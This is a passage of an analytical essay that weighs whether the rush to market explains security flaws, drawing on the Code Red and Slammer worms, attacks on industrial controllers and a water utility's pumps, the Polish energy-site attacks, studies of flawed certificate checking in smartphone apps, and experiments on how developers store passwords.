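Worms exploited both flaws. When each one struck, researchers at CAIDA, an internet measurement group in San Diego, were recording traffic sent to a large block of addresses with no computers behind them. A machine that repeatedly tried to contact these addresses was almost certainly infected and looking for victims at random.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's patch | 18 June 2001 | 24 July 2002 |
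| Main outbreak | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 |
| Days between them | 31 | 185 |
| Machines infected | more than 359,000 in under 14 hours | at least 75,000 |
| Initial doubling time | about 37 minutes | about 8.5 seconds |

The table uses the patch date from Microsoft's bulletin. CAIDA's paper on Code Red gives 26 June, which would shorten the gap to 23 days.

The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July and could have spread widely then, but its author had made a mistake similar to Netscape's. Every copy started its random numbers from the same seeds and so tried the same list of addresses, most of which other copies had already tried. Somebody corrected this, and on 19 July the new version reached a peak of 2,000 infections a minute.

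Most of the attention went to large corporations, but Moore and colleagues found that the worm mainly hit home users and small businesses. The number of infected machines rose at about eight each morning and fell in the evening, when people went home. Web servers normally run overnight, so the researchers suspected that these were office computers whose users did not know they were running one. According to Microsoft's bulletin, however, the desktop edition of Windows 2000 did not install the web server by default, so someone must have added it or installed the server edition on an office computer.

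The researchers also measured how quickly people patched. Every day from 24 July to 28 August, they tested a random 10,000 of the originally infected machines to see whether they were still vulnerable. In the first week the patched share grew by about 1.5 percent a day, although Code Red was widely reported and experts had predicted a second wave for 1 August. The share rose from 32 to 64 percent only when the second wave came. The groups of addresses with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

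Slammer spread faster than operators could respond. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. At Code Red's pace, a worm takes about eleven hours to go from one infected machine to 359,000. At Slammer's initial pace, going from one to 75,000 would take little more than two minutes, and it slowed down only because its own traffic clogged the network. Many operators blocked that traffic within the hour, long after nearly every vulnerable machine had been infected. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but it reached a nuclear plant, and the congestion alone contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures, which affected people who had never owned SQL Server.

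In both cases Microsoft had written the fix before the attack, but customers still had to install it correctly. An administrator who applied the SQL Server patch and then a separate update, which the program needed to run normally, had to answer "no" if asked whether to overwrite certain files. Answering "yes" could undo the protection. The models in which a vendor ships early and fixes cheaply leave out the work of installing fixes, which falls on hundreds of thousands of customers. The spread of the worms shows how many of them had not done it after one month or even six.

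### The Gates memo and the slow repair

On 15 January 2002, between the two worms, Bill Gates told all Microsoft employees in a memo that security now came before everything else. The Register published the full text in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002). Gates wrote that the company had attracted users in the past by adding features, but that from now on, when features and security conflicted, "we need to choose security".

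The memo is valuable evidence about cause because the man in charge was describing his own company's priorities. He described a preference for features and did not mention deadlines. A firm may hurry in order to have the most features, but one with this preference would probably use an extra six months to add more of them. His reason for changing course was also commercial, since customers who did not trust Microsoft would not adopt .NET, its new platform. This fits Anderson and Moore's prediction that a vendor adds security once it dominates its market, although the embarrassments of 2001 explain the timing just as well.

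Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted Trustworthy Computing as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance because it came from the top of the company. eWeek's *Gates: Security Over Features* noted that Microsoft had always gone back to concentrating on usability.

This time Microsoft stopped development so that its programmers could take security training. A USENIX conference slide, *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, cites a New York Times report that 7,000 programmers would halt development for February. The longer-lasting result was the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps that programmers must follow while they develop a product. According to Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10*, it was meant to catch problems early instead of retrofitting security at the end. It began with Windows, and until the company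 adapted it, other teams complained that it suited only Windows, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

Within days of the memo, Schneier and Shostack warned in *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) that progress towards trustworthy software is harder to judge than progress on performance or features. Comparing the number of security bulletins before and after the reform is a poor measure, because bulletins cover different numbers of flaws. The one for Code Red covered a single flaw and the one for Slammer covered three, so Microsoft could halve its count by putting more fixes in each. The count also depends on how many people are looking for flaws and how long a product has been on sale. Slammer is not evidence against the reform, because it attacked a product that Microsoft had released in 2000, before the reform began.

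Microsoft gave its programmers time, training, better tools and new instructions all at once, and any of these could have reduced the number of flaws. Even a real improvement would therefore not show that haste had caused the earlier flaws.

Web encryption took much longer to repair than Windows. Netscape, the leading browser, offered it from 1995, but most page loads were not encrypted until around 2017. Each website had to switch to encryption separately, and for most of that time it usually had to buy a certificate, a file that confirms the site's identity. A site that published recipes or train times gained little by paying, even if its visitors would have benefited. The two-decade delay looks like the result of websites having to pay for protection that their visitors needed, and Netscape's hurry in 1995 can hardly account for it.

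### How much of this haste can explain

None of these documents shows anyone at Netscape or Microsoft dropping a known protection to meet a deadline. Netscape's refusal of Bidzos's review comes closest, and an internal Netscape note giving the reason could show whether a deadline was the cause.

Programmers also made these errors without a race to market. Unchecked buffers appeared in university software in 1988 and in commercial software in 2001 and 2003. In early 2001 two other worms, Ramen and Lion, spread through programs that were free to copy: a file server that came with Red Hat Linux, and BIND, which translates internet names into addresses. Time pressure may still make such errors more common.

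Ramen and Lion spread much less widely than Code Red, which might mean that free software had fewer flaws, that fewer people ran the vulnerable versions, or that their administrators patched sooner. A count of infected machines cannot distinguish between these explanations. Microsoft's critics could cite the 359,000 machines Code Red infected as proof of careless programming, and Microsoft could reply, as it often did, that attackers choose popular targets.

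## Remote industrial control in incident reports and scans

Industrial equipment stays in use much longer than a browser or a database program. A water company may run a pump for decades on the controller that came with it, so a gap in the controller's design can last just as long. In Kallberg's second precedent, equipment may have been designed in one decade, installed in another and connected to a network in a third.

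### How a controller takes orders

In a typical sewage pumping station, a sensor measures the level in a tank and sends the reading to a controller, a small, rugged computer. The controller runs a stored program, which might start the pump when the level reaches three metres and stop it when the level falls to one. An operator in a control room sees the level on a screen and can overrule the program by clicking a button. A SCADA system connects that screen to many controllers.

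Each click becomes a short message. One common format is Modbus, which the American manufacturer Modicon introduced in 1979. A Modbus message contains the number of the receiving controller, a code for the action, the details, and a checksum, which is a number calculated from the rest of the message. In words, it might read "controller 14, set a switch, number 2, off". Controller 14 repeats the calculation to check that electrical noise has not garbled the message. If the results match, it turns the switch off.

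The checksum doesn't stop an attacker, since anyone can calculate it from the published rules. The message also has no field for a password or any other proof of who sent it. The controller will therefore carry out any well-formed command from anyone, as its designers intended. This was reasonable when the cable ran inside a locked building, because someone who could reach the cable could probably reach the pump's off switch as well.

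### Who gained from the connections

Operators connected their sites mainly to avoid visiting them. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* describes how the council of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, used two-way radio to control 142 pumping stations spread over some 1,157 square kilometres. Polish wind and solar farms feed the grid through substations that usually have no staff.

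Suppliers also benefited because they could service equipment from their own offices, first by telephone modem and later over the internet. Managers could see data from the plant on the company network. SecurityFocus (2003) reported that links between plant and corporate networks were becoming more common in the nuclear industry.

Every new link let more people send commands. An attacker using radio needed the right equipment and had to be within range, but one using the internet could be on another continent. Operators and their contractors saved money, while people living downstream bore part of the risk.

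### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Vitek Boden had supervised the installation of Maroochy's SCADA system for the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999, and the council then turned him down for a job. Over the next few months he drove around the area with a stolen controller of the type used in the pumping stations, a laptop carrying Hunter Watertech's configuration software, and a two-way radio. Abrams and Weiss counted at least 46 such trips.

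The council's stations were identified only by number, and Boden programmed the stolen controller to use the number of one of them. A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager noticed that station 14 seemed to be sending messages that corrupted the system, but when he went there he found it working properly. He renumbered the real station 14 as station 3, so that any further message from "14" had to be false. Boden then changed his controller's number too and began sending messages as station 1.

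Boden's commands stopped pumps and silenced alarms. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds, killing marine life. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) put the cost at A$176,000 for the council and more than A$500,000 for Hunter Watertech. The supplier thus paid nearly three times as much as its customer, whereas with software the customer usually pays more.

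The system was new, so its age does not explain its weak security. It kept no log of its messages until Hunter Watertech installed a logging program in February 2000, and people at first blamed installation errors for the faults. Abrams and Weiss found no security policies or defences, and judged that the contract did not adequately set out the supplier's responsibilities. Neither account mentions a deadline, and Boden had worked on the project for about two years. Encryption would have kept him out only if somebody had changed the keys when he left, because as site supervisor he would probably have known them.

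### Davis-Besse, 2003

The Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on the day it spread around the world. The plant's owner had a firewall that blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used, but the worm came in from the infected server of a software supplier's consultant, over a data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2003), gave this line as one of two main causes. The other was that the plant's computer engineers did not know about Microsoft's six-month-old patch.

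The worm's traffic overloaded the site network. Operators lost a display of the plant's main safety readings for 4 hours 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. The systems that control and protect the reactor kept working. The reactor was already out of service, according to SecurityFocus, and the safety display had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect.

Davis-Besse is a poor example of a race to market. The regulator had warned plants about this kind of connection in February 2002, and the company's information technology staff had dealt with the warning without telling the plant's engineers. Operators commonly leave industrial computers unpatched for fear of interrupting production, but that cannot explain the missing patch either, because the reactor was not running. The regulator found no violation of its requirements. In a letter to the regulator's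 chairman, Congressman Markey (2003) asked whether that meant the requirements were inadequate.

### Default passwords in American plants

From 22 November 2023, attackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards broke into controllers made by the Israeli firm Unitronics at several American water utilities. They left a message on the controllers' screens declaring all Israeli-made equipment a target. According to *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, an advisory from the American infrastructure security agency CISA and its partners, the attackers probably got in because the controllers were reachable from the internet and still had the manufacturer's default password. The campaign compromised at least 75 devices. The known harm was mostly defaced screens, though CISA warned that the same access could have allowed more serious physical effects.

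Unitronics took less than three weeks to release new software, which came out on 12 December and required users to change the password. Such a quick fix would not have delayed the original product by much, so a tight schedule is a weak explanation for leaving it out. More likely, nobody had insisted on it. The agencies thought that customers could reduce the danger but that the manufacturer was ultimately responsible.

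A campaign against controllers made by the American company Rockwell Automation began by March 2026 and did more damage. FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reported disrupted operations and, in a few cases, financial loss. The attackers rented servers abroad, ran Rockwell's own programming software on them, and connected to controllers that owners had left exposed to the internet. They copied the controllers' programs and altered what operators saw on their screens. CPO Magazine reported, after the agencies updated their advisory in July, that in one attack they switched off critical alarms, so controllers could fail without anybody noticing.

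Many of these controllers have a physical switch that, in the "run" position, prevents remote changes to the program. The agencies told owners to use it. But an engineer then has to go to the site each time the program needs changing, so owners lose part of the benefit of connecting the controller.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of snow and frost, attackers damaged equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes the attack in unusual detail. Two equipment makers, Hitachi Energy and Mikronika, confirmed its account of their own devices. CERT Polska blamed a group that analysts associate with Russia's security service, the FSB, while two security firms, ESET and Dragos, suspected a different one, according to The Hacker News (2026).

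Every farm had a device that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. Its login page was on the internet and asked for no second proof of identity beyond the password. Operators in this industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen password may have opened many of them. Once inside, the attackers mostly used default passwords:

- On Hitachi controllers they logged in to an account called "Default" and installed corrupted software, which made the controllers restart endlessly.
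- On Mikronika controllers they used a default login with full privileges and gave a command to delete every file.
- On the Moxa devices that link older equipment to the network, they changed the password and set an unreachable address, to slow down repairs.

Better protection was already available for some of this equipment. Newer Hitachi software could check a digital signature before accepting an update, but owners had to turn the check on, and none had. A flaw in those versions would also have let an attacker bypass the check. Hitachi's protection relays, which detect electrical faults, had a default account that would have switched off automatically if the installers had followed the manufacturer's instructions.

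Some of the operators' Windows computers still had the default password that installers had set, and the attackers got into them and wiped data. Where the password was different, the attackers tried to break it but failed, and did no damage to the computer. All of these sites faced the same attackers with the same tools, so this is close to a controlled comparison and good evidence that default passwords mattered. It doesn't show why some installers changed the passwords and others did not.

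The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 had stopped. The attackers also tried to wipe computers at a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them.

The attackers got further at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traced their route from a wind farm's mobile router into the grid operator's private cellular network, and from there to a controller at the plant that still had its default password. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system, but the staff restored both before any customer lost heat or electricity. The staff had first blamed maintenance contractors, much as people in Maroochy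 had blamed the installation.

The grid operator required all its communication with the substations' controllers to go through a serial link, to make an attack on its own network harder. But it had set no rules for the router's administration page, and the private network let any device on it contact any other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland. Users appear to have trusted the private network much as Modbus's designers trusted a cable in a locked building.

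### Counting flaws and exposed devices

Incident reports cover only sites that were attacked. OT:ICEFALL, a 2022 study by the security company Forescout, looked at the products themselves (OT stands for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment). It found 56 vulnerabilities due to insecure design in products from ten vendors. CISA (2022) issued warnings about them and listed four categories: insecure engineering protocols, weak encryption or broken login checks, insecure software updates, and built-in functions that let attackers run their own code. Ten years earlier, Project Basecamp, a volunteer effort organised by the consultancy Digital Bond, had found similar gaps in several widely used controllers.

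Nine of the 56 flaws concerned protocols that, like Modbus, have no authentication. More than a third let an attacker obtain or misuse login credentials, so the designers of many products had included a login check but built it badly. Forescout also reported that 74 percent of the affected product families had some form of security certification. Dark Reading's *56 Vulnerabilities Discovered in OT Products From 10 Different Vendors* reported Forescout's explanation that the certifiers may have examined too little of each product or concentrated on whether its functions worked. Anderson had similar doubts about evaluations that the vendor pays for.

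Forescout sells security products and went looking for flaws of this kind, so its study doesn't measure how common they are among all industrial products. The 74 percent doesn't mean that three-quarters of certified products are flawed, because if nearly every large vendor certifies its products, a list of flawed products will consist mostly of certified ones. Forescout later raised its totals to 61 vulnerabilities and 13 manufacturers because it had searched more, so the increase doesn't show whether the products had got worse.

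Internet scans instead estimate how many controllers a stranger can reach. BleepingComputer's *Nearly 4,000 US industrial devices exposed to Iranian cyberattacks* gave a figure for spring 2026, when the campaign against Rockwell's controllers became public. The figure is rough because a scanner counts addresses that respond like a controller. Some may belong to decoys that researchers set up to study attackers, and a device whose address changes during the scan can be counted twice. An exposed controller is also in less danger if its switch is set to "run".

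Such scans can also miss real danger. CERT Polska found that the controller at the smaller heating plant had not been visible on the internet, so a scan would have missed it. Attackers still reached it through the private network and stopped a turbine.

### Where haste may have played a part

None of these accounts describes a vendor that dropped a protection to beat a rival to market. The Maroochy contract neglected security. At Davis-Besse, one department did not tell another what it knew. Operators elsewhere connected equipment to save labour and often did nothing to protect it. The Queensland Audit Office's 2016–17 report on water infrastructure noted that organisations commonly secure their financial systems but not always the computers that control their plant. This looks like ordinary cost saving, and operators would probably have made the same savings even with an extra year.

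The installers of the Polish farms are the most likely to have rushed. Changing a default password takes minutes, but a firm that fits out dozens of unmanned substations, each with several devices, saves time by leaving the passwords alone or using the same one everywhere. A rush to connect new wind and solar capacity would explain this, but so would contracts awarded to the lowest bidder. CERT Polska did not report the installers' schedules or prices. After the attacks, CISA and the US Department of Energy advised operators to make their installers and suppliers enforce password changes, according to Manufacturing Business Technology.

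Switching costs give vendors of industrial equipment a reason to hurry, since the first sale to a utility with 142 stations may decide which firm supplies it for decades. Incident reports don't include the design records or bids needed to tell whether vendors cut security to win such sales.

### Why a retrofit takes so long

CISA's February 2026 guidance, as quoted by the American government technology news site MeriTalk, states that secure versions of industrial protocols have existed for more than twenty years. To find out why so few operators use them, the agency interviewed owners and operators and worked with manufacturers and standards bodies, according to WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026). The operators' reasons are plausible, although people explaining why they have not done something may prefer to blame cost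 and risk rather than inattention.

Part of the difficulty is that the equipment at both ends of a connection has to change. A utility with 142 stations, whose controllers last twenty years, would replace about seven a year if it bought secure ones only when the old ones wore out. After ten years, half the stations would still accept forged commands. Throughout that time, the central computer would have to use both the old protocol and the new one, and an attacker could look for a station that still used the old one.

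The utility can instead keep the old controllers and put a gateway in front of them to authenticate traffic. This is cheaper, but it does not protect messages beyond the gateway, as Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* explained. An intruder already inside the pumping station's network could still send commands to the pump.

Operators also fear that security measures will stop the plant. Secure protocols often rely on digital certificates, which expire. An expired certificate that would only block a web page in a browser may cause a controller to ignore a genuine command to open a valve. The operator bears this risk along with the cost and extra complexity, as Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) observed, and some sites cannot add encryption safely at all.

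But the long life of the equipment cannot be the whole explanation, because twenty years is enough time to replace every twenty-year-old controller once. If the old protocols are still in wide use, many operators must have bought new equipment without the protection or, like the Polish farms with their unused signature check, never turned it on. Advice that the FBI circulated in 2025 therefore focused on purchasing. It recommended products that have no default passwords, have outdated protocols switched off, authenticate communication and give an obvious warning when a certificate expires.

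## Smartphone apps in large-scale code analyses

Smartphone apps fit Kallberg's claim better than internet protocols or pump controllers do, because app developers competed from the start. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 and Google opened the Android Market that October. For $99 a year at Apple or a one-time $25 fee at Google, anyone who could program could offer software to phone owners without a publisher or a shop. *A Study of Android Application Security* (Enck, Octeau and colleagues, 2011) warned that these low barriers to entry increased the security risk for users.

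The stores also ranked apps by popularity, which favoured those released early. An app near the top of a list is easy to find, so more people download it and it stays near the top. This first-mover advantage was weaker than Microsoft's with Windows, because someone who dislikes a torch app can replace it within a minute. The pressure to release quickly was probably also different for a game studio than for a bank whose customers already had accounts.

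App stores were very convenient for researchers because they held hundreds of thousands of products in one format, many of them free. Researchers could not download pump controllers, for example, on that scale.

### Reading the code and running it

In static analysis, researchers examine an app's code without running it. Enck and colleagues studied 1,100 apps, the 50 most popular free ones in each of the Android Market's 22 categories on 1 September 2010. Phones receive apps as compact instructions that are hard to read, so the researchers wrote a decompiler, a program that turns these back into something like the original code. It ran for almost 500 hours and recovered 21 million lines. A commercial tool then traced how information moves through the code. If one line reads the phone's identification number and that number can reach a line that sends data to the internet, the tool reports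 a possible leak.

Static analysis can raise false alarms, because an app may contain code that never runs. In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, the security researcher Jon Oberheide pointed out that many developers write code that switches off a security check during testing but never runs on customers' phones. Static analysis can also miss real leaks. Earlier researchers had seen a popular advertising library, AdMob, send users' locations over the network, but Enck's tool found nothing because the decompiler had failed on the relevant code.

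In dynamic analysis, researchers run the app and watch or attack it. An attack that works proves the flaw is real, but the testers see only what they happen to trigger. *Experimenting with SSL Vulnerabilities in Android Apps* (Bentham's Gaze, 2015) described nine vulnerable apps that static analysis caught and dynamic analysis missed. In seven of them, the flaw was in a library that sends crash reports, and the simulated user never triggered it. Running apps is also slow. An earlier dynamic study that Enck led covered 30 apps.

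Researchers can use static analysis to choose which apps to attack. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2020) reports that one team did this in 2014 with 23,418 Android apps. Static analysis flagged 1,453 apps, and the attacks confirmed that 726 of them were vulnerable. The rest may have been false alarms, or the attacks may not have reached the faulty code.

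### From 8 percent to 88 percent

Enck and colleagues found a good deal of carelessness. They identified 33 apps that could send phone identifiers over the network, and manual inspection confirmed all but one. Companies used the identifiers for tracking and sometimes as account numbers. Another 92 apps broadcast data inside the phone that any other app could receive, and one of them exposed the user's location. But the researchers found no flaw that would let an attacker take control of a phone. Some components had names like "TrustAllSSLSocketFactory", which the researchers noted as a potential weakness but did not investigate further.

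In 2012, Sascha Fahl and colleagues studied Android apps that fail to check whom they are connecting to. When an app opens an encrypted connection to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate. The app should check that an authority it trusts issued the certificate, that the certificate is for the bank's address, and that it has not expired. Android does all this by default. If a developer switches the checks off, someone running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot in a café can present their own certificate. The app then encrypts the customer's password and sends it to the attacker, who can read it and pass it on to the bank without the customer noticing.

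Fahl's team examined 13,500 popular free Android apps and found that 8 percent had certificate-checking code that left them open to this attack. The next year they inspected 1,009 iPhone apps by hand and found similar problems in 14 percent. Apple reviewed apps before selling them, so its reviewers had evidently missed these problems.

In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues reported a much higher figure for cryptography in general. They wrote a program to check how apps use Android's encryption functions. Of the 11,748 apps that used them, 10,327, or 88 percent, contained at least one mistake. A typical mistake is to write the secret key into the app itself, so that every customer has the same key and anyone with a decompiler can read it. Feichtner's *A Comparative Study of Misapplied Crypto in Android and iOS* cites a comparable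 figure of 82 percent for iPhone apps.

The 88 percent leaves out apps that did not use encryption functions, some of which probably should have. It also counts mistakes regardless of severity, so it would include an app that uses a weak method to scramble a game's high scores, which hardly endangers anyone. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, observed that the studies reporting misuse in 87 to 96 percent of apps that use encryption functions had not examined whether their findings were valid or how severe they were. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* described a smaller but more careful check, in which researchers took apart 28 apps that a dynamic tool had flagged. They found that an attacker could exploit 14 of them, in some cases only after gaining special privileges on the phone.

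### What HTC, Fandango and Credit Karma skipped

Code analyses reveal flaws in apps but not how the flaws got there. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigated three companies and published what it believed they had failed to do. All three settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

HTC made phones and tablets and wrote some of the software on them. iTnews' *HTC settles crap coding case* quoted the FTC as saying that the company had not trained its engineers adequately in security or tested its software for vulnerabilities, had ignored well-known rules for secure programming, and had no process for dealing with warnings from outsiders. The settlement, which the FTC announced in February 2013, required patches for millions of devices and an independent security assessment every other year for 20 years. A process for receiving warnings costs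 little and doesn't delay a launch, so haste is a poor explanation for at least that failing.

The FTC (2014) alleged that Fandango, which sold cinema tickets, and Credit Karma, which showed people their credit scores, had disabled certificate checking in their apps while promising customers that their data was secure. A researcher wrote to Fandango about the flaw. According to Threatpost's *FTC Settles With Fandango, Credit Karma Over SSL Issues in Mobile Apps*, he received an automatic reply on how to reset a password, and the customer service system marked his message "resolved".

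Credit Karma had hired another firm to write its iPhone app and had allowed it to switch off the check "in testing only". Nobody made sure that the check was switched back on before release. A user then warned the company. SC Media's *Fandango, Credit Karma settle FTC charges of poor app security* quoted the FTC as saying that, a month later, Credit Karma released its Android app with the same flaw, without testing it first.

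Of the cases in Kallberg's three precedents, this comes closest to a company shipping a product with a flaw it had heard about. A month was plenty of time to restore a check that Android performs by default. But the FTC's account does not mention a launch deadline, and the warning may have stopped at a help desk, as Fandango's did. The orders the FTC (2014) approved that August require both companies to set up security programmes covering the development of their apps and to undergo independent assessments. Both measures would help whether the cause was haste or disorganisation.

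### Where the missing deadlines matter

None of the large studies recorded apps' deadlines or how developers spent the last week before release, so counts of flaws alone cannot establish that haste was to blame. Some of the evidence seems to point away from haste. Certificate checking works unless somebody turns it off, so a developer with no time to think about security would have had a secure connection by doing nothing.

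Haste may still explain why developers turned off certificate checks. A company's test server often uses a certificate the company made itself, which the app rejects. Setting up a proper one might take an afternoon, while code that accepts every certificate can be copied from a website in a few minutes. The app still works if the developer forgets to remove that code. Oltrogge and colleagues found 41 released apps that trusted certificates from traffic-interception tools, which developers use in testing. This shows that testing shortcuts reach customers, but a developer with plenty of time might forget to remove them just as easily.

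Shared code makes the cause harder to find. At least 51 percent of the apps that Enck and colleagues studied contained advertising or analytics libraries written by other companies, and one app had eight. Apps published by CBS Sports and USA Today contained outside developers' toolkits that collected phone identifiers. Oltrogge examined 13 online services that build apps automatically and found that six produced faulty certificate checks. A thousand vulnerable apps may therefore share one programmer's mistake, and that programmer may not have been rushed.

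Other researchers have blamed programming interfaces. In 2012, Georgiev and colleagues found broken certificate checks in many kinds of software and traced them to confusing interfaces and a lack of safe defaults. *CryptoAPI Bench* (2019) lists such interfaces among the causes of cryptographic mistakes, along with poor training and bad advice on programmers' forums. It adds that most developers have tight deadlines and so put little effort into improving their knowledge. This is a plausible link between haste and ignorance, but the paper cites it from other work and itself compares tools that detect mistakes.

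The same flaw also appeared in software outside the app stores. In 2015 a team checked applications for Ubuntu, a free operating system, and found 27 new vulnerabilities in how they made encrypted connections. Many of the volunteers who write such programs have nothing to sell. The study didn't give a rate comparable to Fahl's 8 percent, so smartphone app developers may still have made the mistake more often.

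### Changing the default for everyone

Apple and Google control the main app stores and write the phones' operating systems. They can therefore change what an app does even when its developer does nothing, and can refuse to distribute apps that don't comply. Nobody had this remedy for industrial controllers.

In 2015 Apple introduced App Transport Security, which blocked unencrypted connections unless the developer declared an exception. In June 2016 Apple told developers that it would require their apps to support the feature by the end of the year. Days before the deadline, Apple extended it to give developers more time to prepare, without setting a new date. A platform owner needs developers, as Anderson argued, and enforcing the rule on time would have meant rejecting updates to apps that iPhone owners already used.

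Google first addressed the certificate checks. During 2016 and 2017 it announced that its store, by then called Google Play, would reject apps with three kinds of faulty checking code. It then changed the default in Android 9, released in August 2018, to block unencrypted connections unless the developer allowed them. At first this affected only apps built for Android 9 or later. Google Play stopped accepting new apps built for older versions in August 2019, and applied the same rule to updates that November. This default took 15 months to extend to all new apps and updates, whereas a water company that replaces its controllers as they wear out might need twenty years to change them all.

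Oltrogge, Fahl and colleagues measured how developers responded. They collected 1,335,322 free Android apps that had been updated since August 2016. Only 99,212 of these, or 7 percent, had their own settings file for network security, and 89 percent of those files made the app less secure than Android's defaults. Developers who are happy with the defaults have no reason to write a settings file, so the 89 percent figure does not represent Android apps in general.

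A better measure counts only the 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later, to which the new default applied. Of these, 84,060 used the settings file to allow unencrypted traffic to some or all addresses, and 174,369 used an older switch to allow it to all addresses. Between 42 and 46 percent of the apps had opted out, depending on how much the two groups overlap. More than half kept the default, but the count doesn't show how many of them would have encrypted everything anyway.

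The researchers picked 20 apps that had opted out and seemed likely to handle sensitive data, then monitored their traffic. Eleven sent login details, such as passwords or email addresses, without encryption.

Some developers had opted out without much thought. The researchers found 1,609 apps containing a passage from the instructions of MoPub, an advertising service, which told developers to allow unencrypted traffic everywhere. The developers had also copied the passage's exception for "example.com", a placeholder address. Oltrogge and colleagues thought that opting out was usually unnecessary because the servers often supported encryption, though they found a working encrypted connection for only 8,935 of the 84,060 apps, or about 11 percent. Many of the other developers may have depended on a server that somebody else ran and had not upgraded.

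Professional developers did this too. Apps with many downloads were more likely to have their own settings file, and WhatsApp and Google's own YouTube and Gmail used one to allow unencrypted traffic.

Google's checks on apps submitted to its store were weaker than its default. Oltrogge and colleagues wrote 18 test apps, each with a known flaw in its certificate checking, and submitted them to Google Play as an innocent developer might. Google Play accepted 16. One of those did not check certificates at all and had a component named "TrustAllTrustManager", the most common name for such code in the 2012 study. The researchers withdrew each app at once, before anyone installed it. One of the two apps that Google blocked contained an old version of the same crash-reporting library that the dynamic tests described on Bentham's Gaze had missed.

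Google had not published how its checks worked, so it is unclear whether it was being lenient with developers or had built a poor filter. The researchers noted that existing tools would have caught their test apps. They ran one of these tools on 15,000 current apps and found faulty certificate checks in 5,511, or 37 percent. This figure can't be compared directly with Fahl's 8 percent, because the newer tool works differently and also counts code that never runs, but it suggests that the store's checks had not eliminated the problem.

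In 2024 *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* traced faults in certificate checking in popular Android apps to whoever had written the code. It found that many apps contain code that replaces the phone's standard certificate check with a faulty one, or with none, for every connection the app makes. When that code comes from an outside library, the app's developers can take all the time they need and still release an app that accepts any server as genuine.

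## Experiments, surveys and release data on haste and security

In an experiment, researchers can control how much time programmers have and what they are asked to do, neither of which is visible in a finished app. Several have used password storage as the test, because almost every online service needs it and experts largely agree on how to do it.

If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who steals the database can read them. A secure website stores only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. When a customer logs in, the site hashes what they type and compares the two results. Before hashing, it adds a random value, called a salt, so that two customers with the same password have different hashes. It also repeats the calculation a thousand times or more to slow down anyone guessing passwords. Developers can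 do all of this in a few lines of code using ready-made functions.

### Students with a day to spare

For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn most of a working day to write the registration code for a social network. They told ten to store the passwords securely, and told the other ten that the study was about how easy certain programming frameworks are to use. Half of each group had a framework with a ready-made function for secure storage.

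None of the students in the second group protected the passwords at all. In the group that had been told about security, seven of the ten at least hashed the passwords, and four scored six points out of seven, which the researchers counted as secure. Three of those four used the ready-made function.

Lack of time hardly explains this. The fastest student in the second group had the ready-made function and could explain hashing and salting in the interview afterwards, but stored the passwords as plain text and finished in two hours and one minute. The students who had to think about security took about 25 minutes longer on average than the others (4 hours 23 minutes against 3 hours 58 minutes), but that difference could be chance because individual times ranged from two to seven hours.

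Eight of the ten in the second group said the task did not require security or that they did not know it did. Some students in an earlier pilot added secure storage after the closing questionnaire mentioned it, so they had the skill and the time. One student who had received the instruction but still used plain text attributed this to being lazy.

### Freelancers with no deadline

Many students said that they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, tested this by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to write similar code for a photo-sharing site, offered them either €100 or €200, and asked about half of them for secure storage. They left one freelancer out of the analysis because he had suspected a study. The first submissions, as the paper originally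 reported them, were:

| | Offered €100 | Offered €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for secure storage | 5 of 9 secure | 8 of 12 secure |
| Not asked | 1 of 11 secure | 3 of 10 secure |

In total, 13 of the 21 freelancers asked for security provided it, compared with 4 of the 21 who were not asked. Security was provided by 11 of the 22 freelancers offered double pay and 6 of the 20 offered the lower rate, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small sample. Submissions counted as secure even if they used outdated hash functions, which an attacker can calculate very quickly. Only seven of the 17 secure submissions scored six points out of seven.

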